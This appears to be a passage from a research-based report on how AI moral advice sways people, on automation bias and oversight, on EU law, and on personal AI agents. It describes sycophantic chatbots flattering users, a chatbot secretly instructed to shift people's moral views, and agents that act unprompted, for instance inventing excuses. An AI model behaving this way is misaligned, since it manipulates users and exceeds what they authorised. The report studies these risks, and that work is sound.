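Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made also varied with the advice they had read, which suggests that many of them had not noticed its effect.

The researchers recruited 1,851 people and analysed only the 767 who could later identify both their adviser and its advice. People who skimmed the advice would often have failed that check, so the effect on everyone who saw it was probably smaller than reported.

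Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments had persuaded people on their merits. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, they repeated the Footbridge experiment with 1,269 people from a US panel and removed the arguments from half of the answers.

| Advice attributed to | Reasons given? | Approved of pushing the man when advised to | Approved when advised not to |
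|---|---|---|---|
| A moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| A moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The arguments made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma.

Few people face such a dilemma, so Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday ones in three studies of people in the UK, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read advice from GPT-4o to act either selfishly or generously. The two kinds of advice moved answers about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale, whether the researchers attributed the advice to GPT-4o or to a philosopher.

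In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with an AI adviser and then answered the dilemma again with its advice in front of them. For half of them, the adviser had earlier given absurd replies, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. These participants rated it much less trustworthy, but its advice on the dilemma shifted their answers as much as it shifted the other participants' answers.

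The third study gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. On a scale from −50 (most selfish) to 50 (most generous), the average answer across those two groups moved from 25.3 to 16.9. Ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that an undersold laptop might feel underappreciated, made people's answers about seven points more generous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that "seems good enough".

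That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The version without reasons still mentioned the $300 offer, so readers could easily have supplied the missing reason. The average answer also stayed on the generous side.

#### When money is at stake

AI advice had no clear effect on how much people chose to donate in one experiment with real money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated GPT-5.5 as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically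 significant.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that people can resist advice they disagree with, because GPT-5.5 affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations. Human advisers did so in 47%, and both almost never challenged a plan outright.

When AI advice takes a definite position, people can move towards it, even on financial questions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for their pension investments. Afterwards, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those who did moved in the recommended direction, though not all the way.

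Advice that only agrees with people can also do harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with a less flattering one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A doctor who already wants to stay silent would therefore learn little from a chatbot's agreement, but might feel more certain.

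#### Whether the effect lasts

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot with secret instructions to change their ratings then discussed some of these acts with them. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than one that avoided moral topics.

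The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer again. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a study in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing. The chatbot's messages were also meant to persuade, so ordinary advice may have weaker effects.

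### Trust does not predict influence

A hospital might expect its staff to be cautious with an AI's moral advice because people say they distrust AI on moral questions. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, and trusted both less when they gave utilitarian advice. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

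Distrust can weaken when people see the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's published answers to 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* advice column, with answers from GPT-4. The model was given one example of Appiah's writing to help it match his style.

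| What the 642 participants saw | Share of choices that favoured AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The first row is not fully comparable with the other two because participants who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would rather receive, while the others said which answer was more useful. The increase of about 19 points may therefore partly reflect the change of question. The comparison between the last two rows is sound and shows that an AI label still puts some people off.

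According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah suggests that the AI did so well because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". If he is right, high ratings are little reason to expect the advice to transfer, because an answer close to one culture's average may be far from another's.

People can also follow an adviser they distrust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their moral judgments towards the AI's advice. An organisation therefore can't rely on a survey of staff attitudes to predict whether staff will question the tool.

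### Whether people notice advice meant for another setting

None of these experiments tested whether people notice that advice was meant for another country or organisation. The 12-country study comes closest in its range of participants, but it compared AI advisers with human advisers, not local advice with foreign advice. Most of the others were each conducted in a single country, and Meincke and colleagues do not report where the participants in their main experiment lived.

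Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) describe an experiment in which an algorithm that based its advice on the judgments of convicted criminals influenced decisions as much as an impartial human adviser did. If people follow advice from such an obviously unsuitable source, they might also follow advice that carries a note saying it reflects American opinion.

People can also adopt foreign habits from suggestions they are free to reject. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI autocomplete led Indian participants to adopt American writing patterns. The experiment was about writing style rather than ethics, but a foreign way of refusing a request or apologising could spread in the same way.

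People sometimes notice a wrong assumption. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbots' answers felt uncomfortable when a chatbot assumed that the user was in the United States. But they were looking for faults, and the assumption was visible. A German doctor who reads only "You must report this patient immediately" would see no sign that the answer assumes another country's rules. As Wang and Suresh point out, an answer that applies the wrong country's rules can still be fluent and confident. People who judge advice by whether it seems good enough would probably accept such an answer.

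Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors in Germany two pieces of advice about the epilepsy case, one written for Germany and one for California, with the place names removed. They could then count how many doctors questioned each one.

### Automation bias and why oversight weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations (errors of commission) and to miss things the output leaves out (errors of omission). For example, a doctor might report a patient because a chatbot wrongly says the law requires it, or forget the hospital's ethics committee because the chatbot did not mention it. Errors of omission are harder to catch because there is no wrong statement to check.

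Automation bias makes human review less useful, because a reviewer who corrects none of a tool's mistakes only delays decisions and occasionally overrides the tool when it is right.

Time pressure and heavy caseloads make checking harder. Suppose a hospital administrator has four hours to review 40 recommendations and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so there is time to check only 16. If two of the 40 are wrong and nothing marks them out, the administrator will on average check fewer than one of them. Most checks will also find nothing wrong, so careful review will start to look like wasted effort. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this affects experts as well as beginners.

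The problem is worse for people with less expertise. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only 46%.

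Checking ethical advice may require expertise the user lacks. A consultant with 30 years in medicine may know little about confidentiality law, and would then be checking that part of a chatbot's answer as a beginner.

Reviewers may also check advice selectively. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people's willingness to act on AI moral verdicts depended partly on whether the verdicts fitted their existing beliefs.

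### What people have tried against it

In the Wharton study by Meincke and colleagues, telling people that advice came from AI made them somewhat less likely to prefer it. In the experiments on moral judgment, telling people this did little to stop the advice from influencing them.

Giving reasons for advice lets a careful reader check it, but does not make people read carefully. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

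**Asking people for their own judgment first** gives them something to compare the advice with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people stop and think, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked the most effective ones least. The task, making meals healthier, had right answers.

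People who answer a moral question before seeing advice can still change their minds. Participants in two of Landes and colleagues' studies did so, and Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, also found that people who had already decided switched when the advice opposed their decision. A change of mind is not always a mistake, however. To find out whether answering first helps, researchers would need to compare people who answer first with people who do not, and include some clearly bad advice.

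**Showing opposing reasons.** Krügel and colleagues recommended in 2023 that users ask a chatbot for alternative arguments, but did not test this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) offers some support from a different task. Two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read in full. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. However, each question had a correct answer in the story. In the diagnosis case, two models could argue skilfully for telling the patient and for staying silent without either mentioning that local law settles the matter.

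Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. AI advice can influence even people with ethical training. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, reported changes in the moral judgments of cadets whose education included ethical decision-making. Accountability has worked better. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A hospital could apply this by asking staff to record why they followed a recommendation, as well as why they rejected one.

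These remedies all take time. If a hospital requires a second opinion and a written justification without reducing doctors' caseloads, it will probably get quick second opinions and copied justifications. It could instead reserve the full procedure for irreversible decisions.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

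Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee approve every output. The oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's top court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only produced the score and that lenders made the decisions.

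The EU court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The EU court was also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because they would have to ask the lender how the score worked, and the lender generally would not know.

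The SCHUFA test depends on how people use an output rather than what the organisation calls the tool. It therefore fits the experimental evidence well, but it is hard to apply because the court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A high rate of agreement would not establish strong reliance, because careful reviewers of a very accurate tool would also agree with it nearly every time. Better evidence would be how often reviewers catch the tool's mistakes and how long they spend on each case.

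The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the tool. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

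Making people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent it. The power to reverse an output helps only someone who has time to consider that output. The EU AI Act's requirements on both points do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

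Much ethical guidance would fall outside both laws. A general chatbot that a doctor consults about confidentiality is not normally a high-risk system, and Article 22 does not cover advice that the doctor actually weighs. Neither law requires the advice to fit the country or profession in which someone uses it.

### Agents that act without being asked

Some AI systems now act for their users instead of advising them. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, including on their own initiative.

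An AI agent that acts for a user can settle small ethical questions that the user never thought to ask. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear their inbox, and a colleague has invited them to a farewell dinner they do not want to attend. The agent has to choose between a frank refusal, a vague one and an invented prior engagement. A polite excuse is normal in some workplaces and would seem dishonest in others. If the agent sends the reply itself, it decides how honest the user is with their colleague.

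A British sales manager might ask an AI agent to send Mid-Autumn gifts to customers in Shanghai. The agent has to choose how much to spend and whether to check each customer's rules on gifts first. If it sends an expensive hamper to a purchasing officer whose employer forbids gifts, the officer may have to explain the hamper before the manager knows it was sent. If the agent had only recommended the hamper, the manager could have objected before it was sent.

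Models may also miss an ethical issue when the user only asks them to do a task. Most models did in TenetBench, the test based on Russian professional codes. An agent that missed the issue and wrote a forbidden document could also send it.

Someone who receives 50 approval requests a day will probably start approving them unread, so asking the user to approve every action is unlikely to restore the human check in practice. An agent could instead ask only before it makes a promise, reveals something about another person, gives a gift or does something it cannot undo. This would leave many small choices to the agent, but the user might then read the requests that matter.

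The law gives little guidance on these choices. An invented excuse or an unsuitable hamper rarely has effects serious enough for Article 22 to apply, and personal agents are not high-risk systems merely because they send messages. The effects could still add up, since one agent might influence how millions of people refuse invitations or choose gifts.

Removing the conversation can also change what a model recommends. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it discussed the decision with people, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70. A user who told an agent to "handle my charitable giving" might therefore get a very different result from one who talked it over first.
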